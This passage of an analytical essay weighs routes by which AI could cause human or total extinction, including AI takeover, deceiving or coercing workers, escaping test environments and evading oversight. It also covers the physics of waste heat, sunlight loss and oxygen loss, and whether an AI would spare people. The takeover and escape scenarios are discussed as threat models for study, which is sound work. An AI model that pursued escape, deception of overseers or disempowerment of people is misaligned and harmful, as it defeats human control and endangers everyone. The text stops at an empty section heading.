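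Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar view by a different method. They break the path to extinction into steps and ask for separate evidence at each one. The steps run from a dangerous AI process, through its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it, to the failure of survival and recovery. Evidence that AI could crash the financial system or start a regional war supports only an early step. Someone who predicts extinction must also explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail.

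Vermeer and his co-authors note that a small population that survived the first disaster could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a Cambridge review of the academic literature, points out that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe people out if they happened now. If the survivors lived beside the ever-growing industrial system that AISafety.info describes, its spread might be the next catastrophe.

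### An AI that still needed people

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a superintelligence would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, replied that an AI that did this would probably kill itself too.

An AI runs on chips that need electricity. People operate the power stations, repair the grid and make the replacement parts. According to AI Impacts, the graphics processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A few firms in different countries dominate each stage, and much of what their engineers know is not written down. If all of those people died at once, the grid would soon fail and the AI would stop.

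A superintelligence might figure out how to do all this work itself. But it could not be sure without trying, and AI Impacts argues that a secret chip industry would be much easier to notice than a lie. To deceive or coerce the workers instead, it would have to control many people in many countries. An AI that did not care about its own survival could go ahead anyway, as some human murderers do. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that the usual argument for AI takeover assumes long-term goals, which an AI can't pursue once it has stopped running.

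One reader objected that AI Impacts had not really tried to think as an AI with this problem would. The reader argued that there are obvious partial solutions, so the main question is how long an AI would need people. An AI that could run on a small share of the world's chips could keep the others as spares, and solar panels can work for decades with little maintenance. The AI would initially need only enough machinery to rebuild the supply chain before the spares ran out. That is far beyond what any machine can do at present, but it is a much lower requirement than replacing every worker at once.

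The argument fails once machines can run the mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. AI Impacts describes an AI acquiring these skills in secret, but companies are openly trying to automate the same work because it would be profitable. If they succeeded, as in Critch's account of industrial dehumanization, humanity would lose the protection that AI Impacts describes without any attack. The argument therefore suggests that a sudden killing is less likely in the near future, but it has almost no bearing on extinction by ordinary means.

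### How fast machines could eat the living world

Physics sets a firmer limit on another sudden scenario, often called "grey goo", in which microscopic machines feed on living matter, use it to copy themselves, and consume the biosphere within hours or days. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas showed that copying speed alone would not prevent this. Machines that doubled their numbers every 100 seconds could in theory convert everything alive in about two hours.

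Heat prevents it. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 million joules, which puts the heat from the last doubling at roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so the time the process must take depends on how much warming the machines allow:

time = heat released ÷ (heat radiated at the new temperature − sunlight absorbed)

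If the machines kept the warming to 4°C, which Freitas thought was close to the level that would be noticed at once, the figures are:

5 × 10²³ J ÷ (1.85 × 10¹⁷ W − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W) ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Machines that did not have to avoid detection could multiply faster. By Freitas's figures, the last doubling would take about four months if the Earth warmed by 19°C, and about 12 days if the surface reached the boiling point of water. At higher temperatures, living matter would boil or burn before the machines could use it, and the heat would already have killed nearly everything on the surface.

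These times are probably too long. Freitas estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, twice the current standard figure, and halving the amount to be consumed halves the time. The time depends even more on efficiency. Machines that released a thousandth as much heat could finish in hours, although Freitas knew of no design that came close. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that machines could kill living things without converting most of their bodies, which might speed up the destruction about tenfold. He also disputed Freitas's confidence that early detection would allow an effective defence, since people detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to stop many of them.

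The heat limit gives humanity very little protection. All the human bodies on Earth weigh roughly 400 million tonnes. At 100 million joules a kilogram, turning them into machines would release only as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun in just under four minutes. Freitas's calculation shows that machines couldn't digest the whole biosphere in an afternoon, but it leaves open the possibility that they could kill every person in that time.

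Freitas also gave a reason to doubt that such machines would sterilise the planet. He calculated that the natural radioactivity of ordinary rock supplies less than a hundred-billionth of the power the machines would need in the same volume, so they would be unlikely to spread to microbes far underground. He thought the machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because one able to feed on every kind of living thing would require long and deliberate design.

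Another of Freitas's estimates is more relevant to a slow decline. He calculated that machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth. Logging or burning below that rate could continue indefinitely without ending life on Earth. But the estimate assumes that plants still have somewhere to grow, so it doesn't apply to land covered by solar panels or factories.

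### Four meanings of "ruled out"

Saying that a scenario has been ruled out can mean that it is physically impossible, that it is possible but very unlikely, that no present AI system could cause it, or that it is unlikely before a certain date. Unlike a physical impossibility, a limit on present systems may disappear with the next model.

The table gives the best-supported sense in which each sudden scenario can be set aside, and what would make it a serious possibility again.

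| Scenario | How far it can be ruled out | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills everyone | Very unlikely with present arsenals, according to RAND | Far larger arsenals, or a second disaster that reached the survivors |
| An AI-made pandemic kills everyone | Beyond present systems | AI that could do the physical work and also reach isolated groups |
| An AI heats the Earth with industrial gases | Beyond present systems | AI in control of large chemical industries, with nobody able to stop it |
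| An AI that depends on people kills them all at once | Very unlikely if the AI has long-term goals | Machines that can run their own supply chain |
| Tiny machines consume the biosphere within hours | Physically impossible for any design known to Freitas | A design about a thousand times more efficient |

Only the fastest form of the last scenario conflicts with physics. Experts also disagree about the first scenario. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that lists both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century but gives each a low likelihood.

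Most of these discussions don't specify a time period. Vermeer mentions forecasts of a 0 to 10% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and says his team doubted that such numbers were much use to governments. Axios described the researchers' warning of September 2026 as a "non-zero chance" within the next decade. A scenario could be very unlikely within ten years but quite likely within two hundred, so someone thinking only of the next ten years might reasonably rule it out.

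The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the fullest assessment of what present systems can do. To escape human control for good, a system would have to combine abilities such as deceiving people, evading oversight, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new hardware, and sustain them for a long time in the real world. At the end of 2025, AI systems had shown only fragments of these abilities, mostly in laboratories. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. In biology, one model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but some experts thought that obtaining equipment and materials and doing the physical work would still be serious obstacles for a novice.

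Parts of this were out of date by late 2026. The longest tasks the report found AI could do reliably were ones that would take a programmer about half an hour, and the models of late 2026 work alone for far longer. Much of the report's evidence also came from simulated computers, whereas the models that escaped their test environments that summer reached real ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system whose skill at cyberattacks calls for continuous monitoring. It still judged present capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because it cites the International AI Safety Report for that judgement.

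The main verdict still holds, because the companies discovered the escapes and remained in control of their systems. A model that its makers can switch off is far from unstoppable. But that gap has narrowed, and the report had warned that the length of task agents could handle was doubling about every seven months.

A limit that matters more for the mundane route is that the report discusses only what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. In a footnote, it excludes passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Gradual disempowerment is passive and needs no deception or self-copying, so the finding that present systems cannot seize control is not evidence against it.

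### No deadline after control is lost

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, raised the broader objection to the RAND study that an AI could take power long before it was able to kill everyone, and could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory estimates that taking control required roughly one death for every 8,000 people.

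If this is right, the difficulty of reaching the last survivors only delays extinction. A remote village that could hide from an attack for a year would have to hide from a permanent ruler for centuries. One reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only methods capable of causing extinction. The Observatory answered that control makes killing everyone easier, and that an AI in charge would be in no hurry.

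The Dutch figure leaves out the soldiers who had already died in that week's fighting. The occupation is also an awkward precedent for a permanent loss of control, because Allied armies ended it after five years. The example still helps the Observatory's argument in one respect, since humanity would have no outside ally to free it. But the argument depends on people never regaining control by themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* stresses that the usual definition of loss of control includes cases where regaining it is extremely costly as well as those where it is impossible. If regaining control were still possible, the people resisting would have time to act, as would the AI.

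The Observatory also adds the words "if desired", so an AI in control would still need a reason to kill the people who remained. Once people posed no threat, it would lose one of the main motives for killing them. Even with a billion years to act, it might never destroy a distant village if it had nothing to gain. Unlimited time is more dangerous when the harm requires no decision. Pollution that builds up slowly, or industry that takes a little more land every year, will eventually reach the village unless something stops it.

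### Deaths that nobody intends

The first item on the RAND team's list is the objective of causing human extinction. The team concludes that in all three of its scenarios extinction "would not be a plausible outcome" unless somebody was seeking it, and Vermeer writes that none of them "could happen by accident". But a route to extinction is mundane only if nobody is seeking extinction, and the team did not test routes of that kind, so it did not find them impossible.

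The study argues that an AI would need intent for two purposes: to hide what it is doing and to pursue survivors after the first blow. It claims that nobody could unintentionally release enough gas to make the Earth uninhabitable, because the release would have to be concealed from human observers. This assumes that the observers would stop it if they knew. But people have watched carbon dioxide build up for decades without stopping it, and observers who had lost political power could watch the release of a worse gas and do nothing. Nor would an AI need to pursue survivors if it changed the whole planet, because the change would reach them wherever they were.

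The geoengineering case therefore gives some support to the worry about the mundane route, because it shows that ordinary industrial output, released into the air, could be enough to kill everyone. The gas would have the same effect whether it came from a plot or from careless factories. But the case doesn't explain why factories would release so much. Today's industry emits only a small fraction of that amount each year, so a machine economy would have to be far larger or far more careless, and nobody with the power to object could be left.

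The other three items on the list apply differently to a mundane route. Machines would still need to control physical industry and run without human maintainers, but people might give them both abilities for commercial reasons. Machines would need to deceive people only if people were still able and willing to stop them, which is a separate question about social resistance.

The team's observations about human numbers, spread and adaptability also apply to extinction as a by-product, because they describe people rather than an attacker. They are reasons to doubt that a by-product that reaches one place at a time would kill everyone. If solar panels replaced farms across most of the world, some people could still live by fishing, or by herding on land the machines did not need. If some rivers were poisoned, communities that drank from other rivers would not be affected.

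Falling birth rates show how much protection this variety gives. Another reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that machines were already "kindly gently extinguishing us" by making life so engaging that people stop having children, and noted that half of humanity now has too few children to replace itself. If every generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to 4,000 in about 36 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone being killed. But some religious and farming communities have large families, and they would make up a growing share of each generation until the decline stopped. Falling births would lead to extinction only if the same influence reached every community and kept working on its descendants.

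Because people live all over the world, a by-product could cause human extinction only by changing conditions everywhere at once, including at the poles and on the most remote islands. Enough waste heat or loss of oxygen from the air would do this. The loss of jobs, wages or farmland in particular countries would not, even if it killed most of humanity.

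## What it would physically take to end organic life

Heat, darkness and lack of oxygen could each affect the whole planet at once, but any of them would kill every person at a level far too mild to kill every microbe. Some microbes could survive complete darkness or air with no oxygen, so heat is the main way a machine economy on Earth could sterilise the planet.

### What living things can survive

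People die of heat when they can no longer cool themselves by sweating. The usual measure of this danger is wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Above about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours, and experiments on volunteers suggest the real limit is a few degrees lower. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports an estimate that 12°C of global warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. It also cites simulations in which rapid warming of only 6°C caused biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that could stand the heat depended on others that couldn't.

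Few plants or animals can grow and reproduce above about 50°C. Some fungi can do so at 60°C, and even the most heat-tolerant photosynthetic bacteria stop photosynthesising a little above 70°C. A microbe from a hot vent on the floor of the Indian Ocean has grown at 122°C in a laboratory, the highest temperature recorded for growth. It lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, so it needs neither sunlight nor oxygen.

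Rock gets roughly 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so microbes could in principle live about four kilometres down under much of the land. Scientists have found microbes nearly three kilometres down in a South African gold mine, and have found roundworms more than a kilometre down.

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, worked out how hard it would be for a disaster from space to kill everything on a planet like the Earth. They concluded that the oceans would shield life from radiation so well that an exploding star would boil the water before its radiation killed everything in it. They therefore calculated the energy needed to heat all the oceans by 100°C:

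1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J/kg per °C × 100°C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules

Only 19 known asteroids, and a few dwarf planets, are heavy enough to deliver that much energy by hitting the Earth. A supernova would have to go off within about 0.13 light-years of the Earth, and the nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light-years away. Sloan and his co-authors concluded that once life exists on an Earth-like planet, almost nothing except changes in the planet's own star is likely to remove it completely.

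The calculation uses the tardigrade as the hardiest organism, which is a mistake for lasting heat. A dried tardigrade can survive 150°C for a few minutes, but an active one dies within about a day at 37 or 38°C. The vent microbes are much tougher. The calculation also leaves out life in deep rock, so its energy figure is a minimum. The low odds of an asteroid impact are no guide to the odds of industry producing the same heat, because industry, unlike asteroids, can multiply.

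### How the Earth gets rid of heat

The Earth's temperature stays roughly steady because the planet radiates about as much energy into space as it absorbs from the Sun. It absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre (W/m²), or about 120,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) over its whole surface.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that an object radiates at a given temperature:

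radiated heat = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a small rise in temperature makes an object radiate a lot more heat. To radiate 240 W/m², an object must be at 255 kelvins, or −18°C. The Earth's surface is warmer, averaging about 15°C, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat leaving the ground, so most of the heat that escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

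Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 TW, or 0.04 W/m² averaged over Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam point out that this is far less than the 2.7 W/m² of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Data centres produce very little of the heat. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That averages 0.055 TW over the year, or about 0.0001 W/m².

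Balbi and Lingam use the fourth-power law to estimate how much waste heat would warm the planet by a given amount:

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat ÷ 240)^¼

By this formula, 6°C of warming takes about 20 W/m², or 10,000 TW. But the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so it probably underestimates the warming. Climate models generally give about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps around 4 W/m². At that rate, 6°C takes only about 8 W/m², or 4,000 TW, which is 200 times all the energy people use today.

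### The runaway greenhouse

A hotter planet normally radiates more heat, which limits the warming. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains how this can fail on a planet with oceans. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which blocks outgoing heat. Once there is enough vapour, nearly all the heat that escapes comes from a layer high in the atmosphere, which stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. The planet then can't radiate more than about 285 to 300 W/m². If it absorbs more than that, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100°C. At that temperature the surface glows, and some of its radiation passes through the steam.

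The Earth now absorbs 240 W/m², so by these figures another 45 to 60 W/m² would be too much. The extra heat need not come from the Sun. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated internally by their stars' gravity, treats internal heat as equivalent to absorbed sunlight and puts the limit at 280 to 310 W/m².

More detailed models disagree about the threshold. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), Leconte, Forget and colleagues simulated the globe in three dimensions and found that dry air over the subtropics lets out more heat than simpler models allow. Even so, the runaway in their model began with only 10% more sunlight than today. With the planet's present reflectivity, that is about 24 W/m² of extra heat. The model's actual increase was larger, because ice melted and the darker surface absorbed more of the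 light. Waste heat would melt ice too, so machines might not have to supply the whole increase. In *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019), the atmosphere reached its limit with 17% more sunlight, or about 41 W/m². A reasonable working range is 40 to 60 W/m², or 20,000 to 30,000 TW, with some chance that less would be enough.

Carbon dioxide alone is unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect. It makes the surface hotter, but it doesn't increase how much heat the planet has to radiate. Goldblatt and Watson don't rule out that people could cause a runaway another way, because nobody understands very hot, wet atmospheres well. They suggest that a gas that absorbed heat at the wavelengths water vapour lets through might lower the limit on how much heat the planet can radiate, and say nobody had investigated this. Several long-lived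 industrial gases of the kind in RAND's geoengineering scenario absorb at those wavelengths.

### From a runaway to a sterile planet

Crossing the limit would only begin the process. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and it takes about 2.66 million joules to heat a kilogram of cold seawater to boiling point and turn it into steam:

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.66 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules

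All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take nearly a thousand years to supply that much energy, even if none of it escaped. In a runaway, most of the energy escapes, and only the surplus above the limit heats the water. If machines pushed the Earth 10 W/m² over the limit, warming the oceans by 100°C would take about 3,500 years, and evaporating them would take about 23,000 years. People and most other complex life would have died long before then. In the simulation by Leconte and colleagues, parts of the continents reached about 100°C before the runaway started.

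Deep rock would take even longer to heat. Heat from the surface needs roughly 30,000 years to travel one kilometre down and, because the time grows with the square of the depth, nearly 300,000 years to travel three. The surface would have to stay well above 122°C throughout.

The machines would also have to keep running, but present-day computer chips fail at between 100 and 200°C, and cooling them becomes harder as the air and sea warm. If the machines broke down, they would stop producing extra heat, and the Earth would probably cool again unless ice loss and cloud changes kept it absorbing too much sunlight. A machine economy would therefore have to rebuild itself to work in conditions that would destroy any of today's data centres before it could sterilise the planet with waste heat.

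### How many doublings away it is

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost twice as much as in 2025. At that pace, their consumption doubles about every five years and two months. The table shows how long their consumption would take to produce various levels of heat if this growth never slowed.

| Heat released | Extra W/m² | TW | Doublings from data centres' use in 2025 | Years at the projected pace |
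|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to all human energy use today | 0.04 | 20 | 8.5 | 44 |
| Enough for about 6°C of warming | 8 | 4,000 | 16 | 83 |
| Low estimate for a runaway greenhouse | 40 | 20,000 | 18.5 | 95 |
| High estimate for a runaway greenhouse | 60 | 30,000 | 19 | 98 |

If machines that build other machines doubled their energy use every year, they would reach the runaway threshold after about 19 doublings, or 19 years. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If electricity use at all data centres grew at that rate every year, it would reach the threshold in about 32 years.

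The uncertainty about the threshold matters little, because halving the threshold would bring the date forward by only one doubling time. The growth rate matters far more, and nobody can forecast it a century ahead. The IEA describes shortages of grid connections, memory chips and power equipment that make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, though it also thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it projects. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, even though efficiency gains have been cutting the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year.

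Early doublings are also much easier than later ones. Six more doublings would raise data centres' electricity use to roughly what the whole world generates now. The final doubling would add at least 10,000 TW, or 500 times all the energy people use today.

### Predictions that AI will overheat the Earth

Balbi and Lingam studied how long any civilisation on an Earth-like planet, with or without AI, could keep increasing its energy use. They found that growth of 1% a year would make the planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrialisation. Starting from today's energy use, their formula gives 6°C of warming after about 630 years at 1% a year, or 320 years at 2%. These figures assume that nearly all energy becomes new heat on Earth and that growth never slows. Balbi and Lingam say a civilisation could avoid the danger by stopping growth or by moving its heavy energy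 use into space.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate a much shorter time in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They find that with growth of 15% a year, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the "Kelvin limit", in 67 years.

The calculation starts from all the energy humanity uses, about 20 TW, and applies to all of it a 15% annual growth rate observed only in data centres. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres at 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. It also puts their recent growth at 12% a year, not 15%. If data centres alone grew at 15% a year, they would reach the Kelvin limit after about 106 years, about 39 years later than the published figure.

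However, the Kelvin limit is far too high as a limit for life. It corresponds to about 430,000 TW, 15 to 20 times the heat that would start a runaway greenhouse, because Nachtrieb and Smith leave the greenhouse effect out of their model. At their starting point and growth rate, the heat would reach the runaway threshold in 46 to 49 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) also notes that people would find the Earth uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point, but it mistakes the starting figure for the energy used by data centres alone.

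In a separate simulation in the paper, AI's energy demand keeps growing until about 2200, when the seas run out of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. Demand would have passed the paper's own boiling point about 70 years before that. The simulation illustrates the effect of exponential growth on large numbers, but it can't predict what would happen on an overheating planet.

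The most alarming date comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They predict that accumulating heat will breach "critical planetary ecological thresholds" in less than 6.5 years, even if it builds up no faster than it does today. The threshold they use is 1.5°C of warming since pre-industrial times, which they take to be 0.3°C away. They multiply that by the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree, then divide by the heat the Earth gains each year:

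0.3°C × 4.76 × 10²³ J/°C ÷ 2.19 × 10²² J a year ≈ 6.5 years

The arithmetic is correct, but the result has almost nothing to do with AI. The Earth is gaining 1.36 W/m², mainly because of greenhouse gases, as the paper says. Heat from data centres is about 1/12,000 of that. If no data centre released any heat, the countdown would be about five hours longer.

Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which uncontrolled AI growth cuts the countdown to four or five years. This would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, at least ten times humanity's total energy use. Nothing in the data on power stations or chip production suggests that this is possible so soon.

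Warming of 1.5°C would not end life on Earth. One prediction is that it would cause an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem. The threshold refers to a long-term average, but 2024 was slightly above it and no such collapse followed. This much warming seriously damages coral reefs, harvests and coastlines, but it is only a quarter of the 6°C in simulations of global biodiversity collapse. A runaway greenhouse would take far more warming than that.

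AI can still add to warming through the fuel burned to power it. When a power station burns gas or coal, the carbon dioxide it releases traps more heat within months than the fire gave off, and goes on trapping heat for centuries. The IEA expects emissions from powering data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. Emissions on that scale would worsen climate change, but they wouldn't sterilise the Earth.

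### Why the source of the power matters

Researchers disagree about whether clean energy would remove the heat problem. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermally safe because they only redirect energy that the Earth already receives. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) says a switch to carbon-free energy would help only temporarily, since further growth would heat the atmosphere anyway. It predicts that the difficulty of getting rid of heat will slow AI down. Zhu and Zhu's view is nearly right about solar panels on the ground, and the second paper's is right about nuclear power.

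Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds new heat to the Earth. A nuclear plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity: 1.5 at the plant and 1 when someone uses the electricity. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down also adds new heat, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth, but only a little over one joule for each joule of electricity.

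Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel on the ground would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam show that perfect panels, which reflected nothing and turned all sunlight into electricity, would add about 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

Real panels do worse than that over pale ground. Suppose a panel turns 20% of the light into electricity and reflects 10%. Desert sand reflects about 35%, so covering it adds 25 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity, the same ratio as beamed power. Grassland reflects about 20%, so the added heat is only 10 units, and over dark forest it is about 2. Compared with fusion, ground solar therefore adds half as much heat per joule of electricity in a desert, a fifth as much on grassland and far less in a forest.

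Solar power on the ground is also limited. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that making all land as dark as the sea would add about 5 W/m². Panels are roughly that dark, so covering every continent with them would warm the planet by perhaps 4°C, far too little for a runaway greenhouse. They would produce roughly 5,000 TW of electricity, a quarter of the lower runaway estimate. A machine economy powered by ground solar would run out of land before it could boil the oceans, but it would kill forests and crops by taking their space and light.

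Sustaining a runaway at 20,000 TW would use up all the coal, oil, gas and uranium resources listed by Nachtrieb and Smith in about one year, if the uranium were used in today's kind of reactor. The deuterium in seawater, which is a fusion fuel, would last about 25 million years at that rate. So a machine economy would almost certainly need fusion or power from space to overheat the Earth, and nobody yet runs a commercial power station of either kind.

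### If the sunlight stopped

Without sunlight, plants would stop growing at once, and the world's stored grain would feed everyone for only a few months. Collectors in space could cause a disaster by blocking only a small part of the light. In climate models, losing somewhat less than a tenth of it is enough to freeze the oceans to the equator, because the spreading ice reflects more light and cools the planet further.

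A shade that blocked a tenth of the Earth's sunlight would have to cover about 13 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Antarctica. All the solar panels made so far would cover about a thousandth of that, and almost all of them are on the ground. The smaller sunshade that Goldblatt and Watson discuss as a defence against warming would block 1.8% of the sunlight, and its parts would wear out within decades. A Dyson sphere without a gap for the Earth would block all the Earth's sunlight.

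Ice covered most of the planet twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago, reaching the tropics and staying for millions of years each time. Algae and many kinds of microbe survived. A similar freeze today would kill nearly all forests, crops and land animals. A few people might last for a while in heated greenhouses with artificial light, if machines didn't take their power supply.

In total darkness even the algae would die. The sea would freeze from the top, but the ice would insulate the water below, and the first kilometre would take at least 4,000 years to form. Sloan and colleagues expect life around volcanic vents on the sea floor to survive the loss of sunlight. They think it could continue even on a planet thrown out of its solar system until the planet's own heat ran out, possibly for as long as a billion years.

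That is true of the vent microbes that live entirely on chemicals from rock and water. The worms, crabs and mussels around the vents breathe oxygen that came from photosynthesis, so they would eventually die too. Microbes in deep rock would barely be affected, so even total darkness would not sterilise the Earth on any timescale that matters for this question.

### If the oxygen went

Supporters of substrate-needs convergence think machines would be better off without oxygen. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of it. Each tonne can rust about 2.33 tonnes of iron, so using up all the oxygen this way would take:

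1.2 × 10¹⁵ × 2.33 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of iron

The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Even if all of it rusted completely, it would take about 1.5 million years at that rate to use up the oxygen in the air. People would die before the oxygen ran out. The air at the top of Everest has about a third as much oxygen as at sea level, and nobody can live there for long. Removing two-thirds of the world's oxygen would still take about a million years.

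The real figure would be higher, because iron ore is mostly rust already. Making steel removes oxygen from the ore, and rusting only puts it back. The net loss of oxygen comes from burning coal in the furnace, and there isn't enough fuel on Earth for that to matter. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in the estimates by Nachtrieb and Smith would use about 4% of the oxygen in the air. Burning every living thing would use about 0.1%. The carbon dioxide from burning that much fuel would be a catastrophe in itself, but there would still be enough oxygen to breathe.

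Killing all the plants wouldn't remove the oxygen quickly either. With nothing to replace it, the weathering of rocks would use it up over millions of years, so animals would starve long before they ran short of oxygen.

Sloan and colleagues argue that even losing the whole atmosphere would not kill life on the sea floor, because water evaporating from the oceans would form a new one. Removing oxygen is therefore a poor example of how machines would end all life as a by-product of their activity.

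### Machines with the power of the whole Sun

All these timescales assume an industry confined to the Earth. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about three billion times what the Earth absorbs. Ten seconds of that output would be enough to evaporate the oceans, and about 20 minutes to lift the top five kilometres of the Earth into space, along with nearly everything that lives in the rock.

A civilisation with a Dyson sphere could sterilise the Earth with a tiny share of its energy, by mining the planet or by sending power there carelessly. But it would already have plenty of energy and material elsewhere, so whether it sterilised the Earth would depend on what it valued.

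The table shows how the three physical routes relate to the four outcomes if industry is confined to the Earth and nearby space. The first outcome, people losing control, has no physical threshold because it could happen without any change in the climate or the air.

| Outcome | Heat needed | Sunlight lost | Oxygen lost | Do present trends reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | None | None | None | Depends on institutions and AI, not on these physical limits |
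| Humans die out | Probably 8,000 to 20,000 TW | About a tenth, for decades | About two-thirds | Heat: only after about 90 years of unbroken growth and with a new power source. Light and oxygen: no |
| Most complex life dies out | 20,000 to 30,000 TW | About a tenth, for centuries | Nearly all | Heat: only after 95 to 98 years of the same growth. Light and oxygen: no |
| The Earth becomes sterile | More than 20,000 to 30,000 TW, probably for hundreds of thousands of years | Even total darkness is not enough | Even total loss is not enough | No |

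## Whether an AI would have reason to spare living things

An AI able to destroy all life might still spare it if it had some small reason to and gave up very little by doing so. Paul Christiano made this point in 2023 in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where Soares argued that a wholly indifferent AI would use up what life needs. Christiano estimated that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually gain. He argued that even a very weak preference about people, for or against them, would therefore outweigh anything the AI could get by taking what they use.

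### What sparing people would cost

Delay accounts for almost all of what an AI would lose by sparing living things. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay that growth by closer to a month than a year. He thought rapid industry ruining the climate was a more important and more plausible threat than an AI enclosing the Sun. The energy in living things was negligible by comparison.

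Because the universe is expanding, a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach only those galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that reach by one light-year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost is:

3 × 1 ÷ (1.65 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

A month's delay means losing about one part in 65 billion. A loss of one billionth corresponds to a delay of five or six years, and a loss of one trillionth to about two days. Christiano's range is therefore reasonable for an AI that plans to spread through space and doesn't mind waiting.

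Yudkowsky objects that an AI would not spare the Earth merely because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the Earth's share of the Sun's light is the same fraction of the total as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Christiano would agree, since his argument also needs the AI to care a little, but he thinks that much caring is common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on helping strangers and protecting the environment. Governments and charities spend over $100 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of the world's output. Species still die out because protecting them all would cost more than people have been willing to pay.

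Also, keeping people alive would take a small share of an AI's resources only if the AI expected to gain most of a universe. For machines confined to the Earth, the land and sunlight that people need are a large part of what is available. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, many separate owners compare the income from wheat with the income from solar panels, and nobody weighs humanity's survival against distant galaxies. Christiano's argument is therefore a much better answer to Soares than to those who warn of gradual disempowerment, unless some AI system or group of systems can make decisions for the whole economy.

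### Greenblatt's estimates

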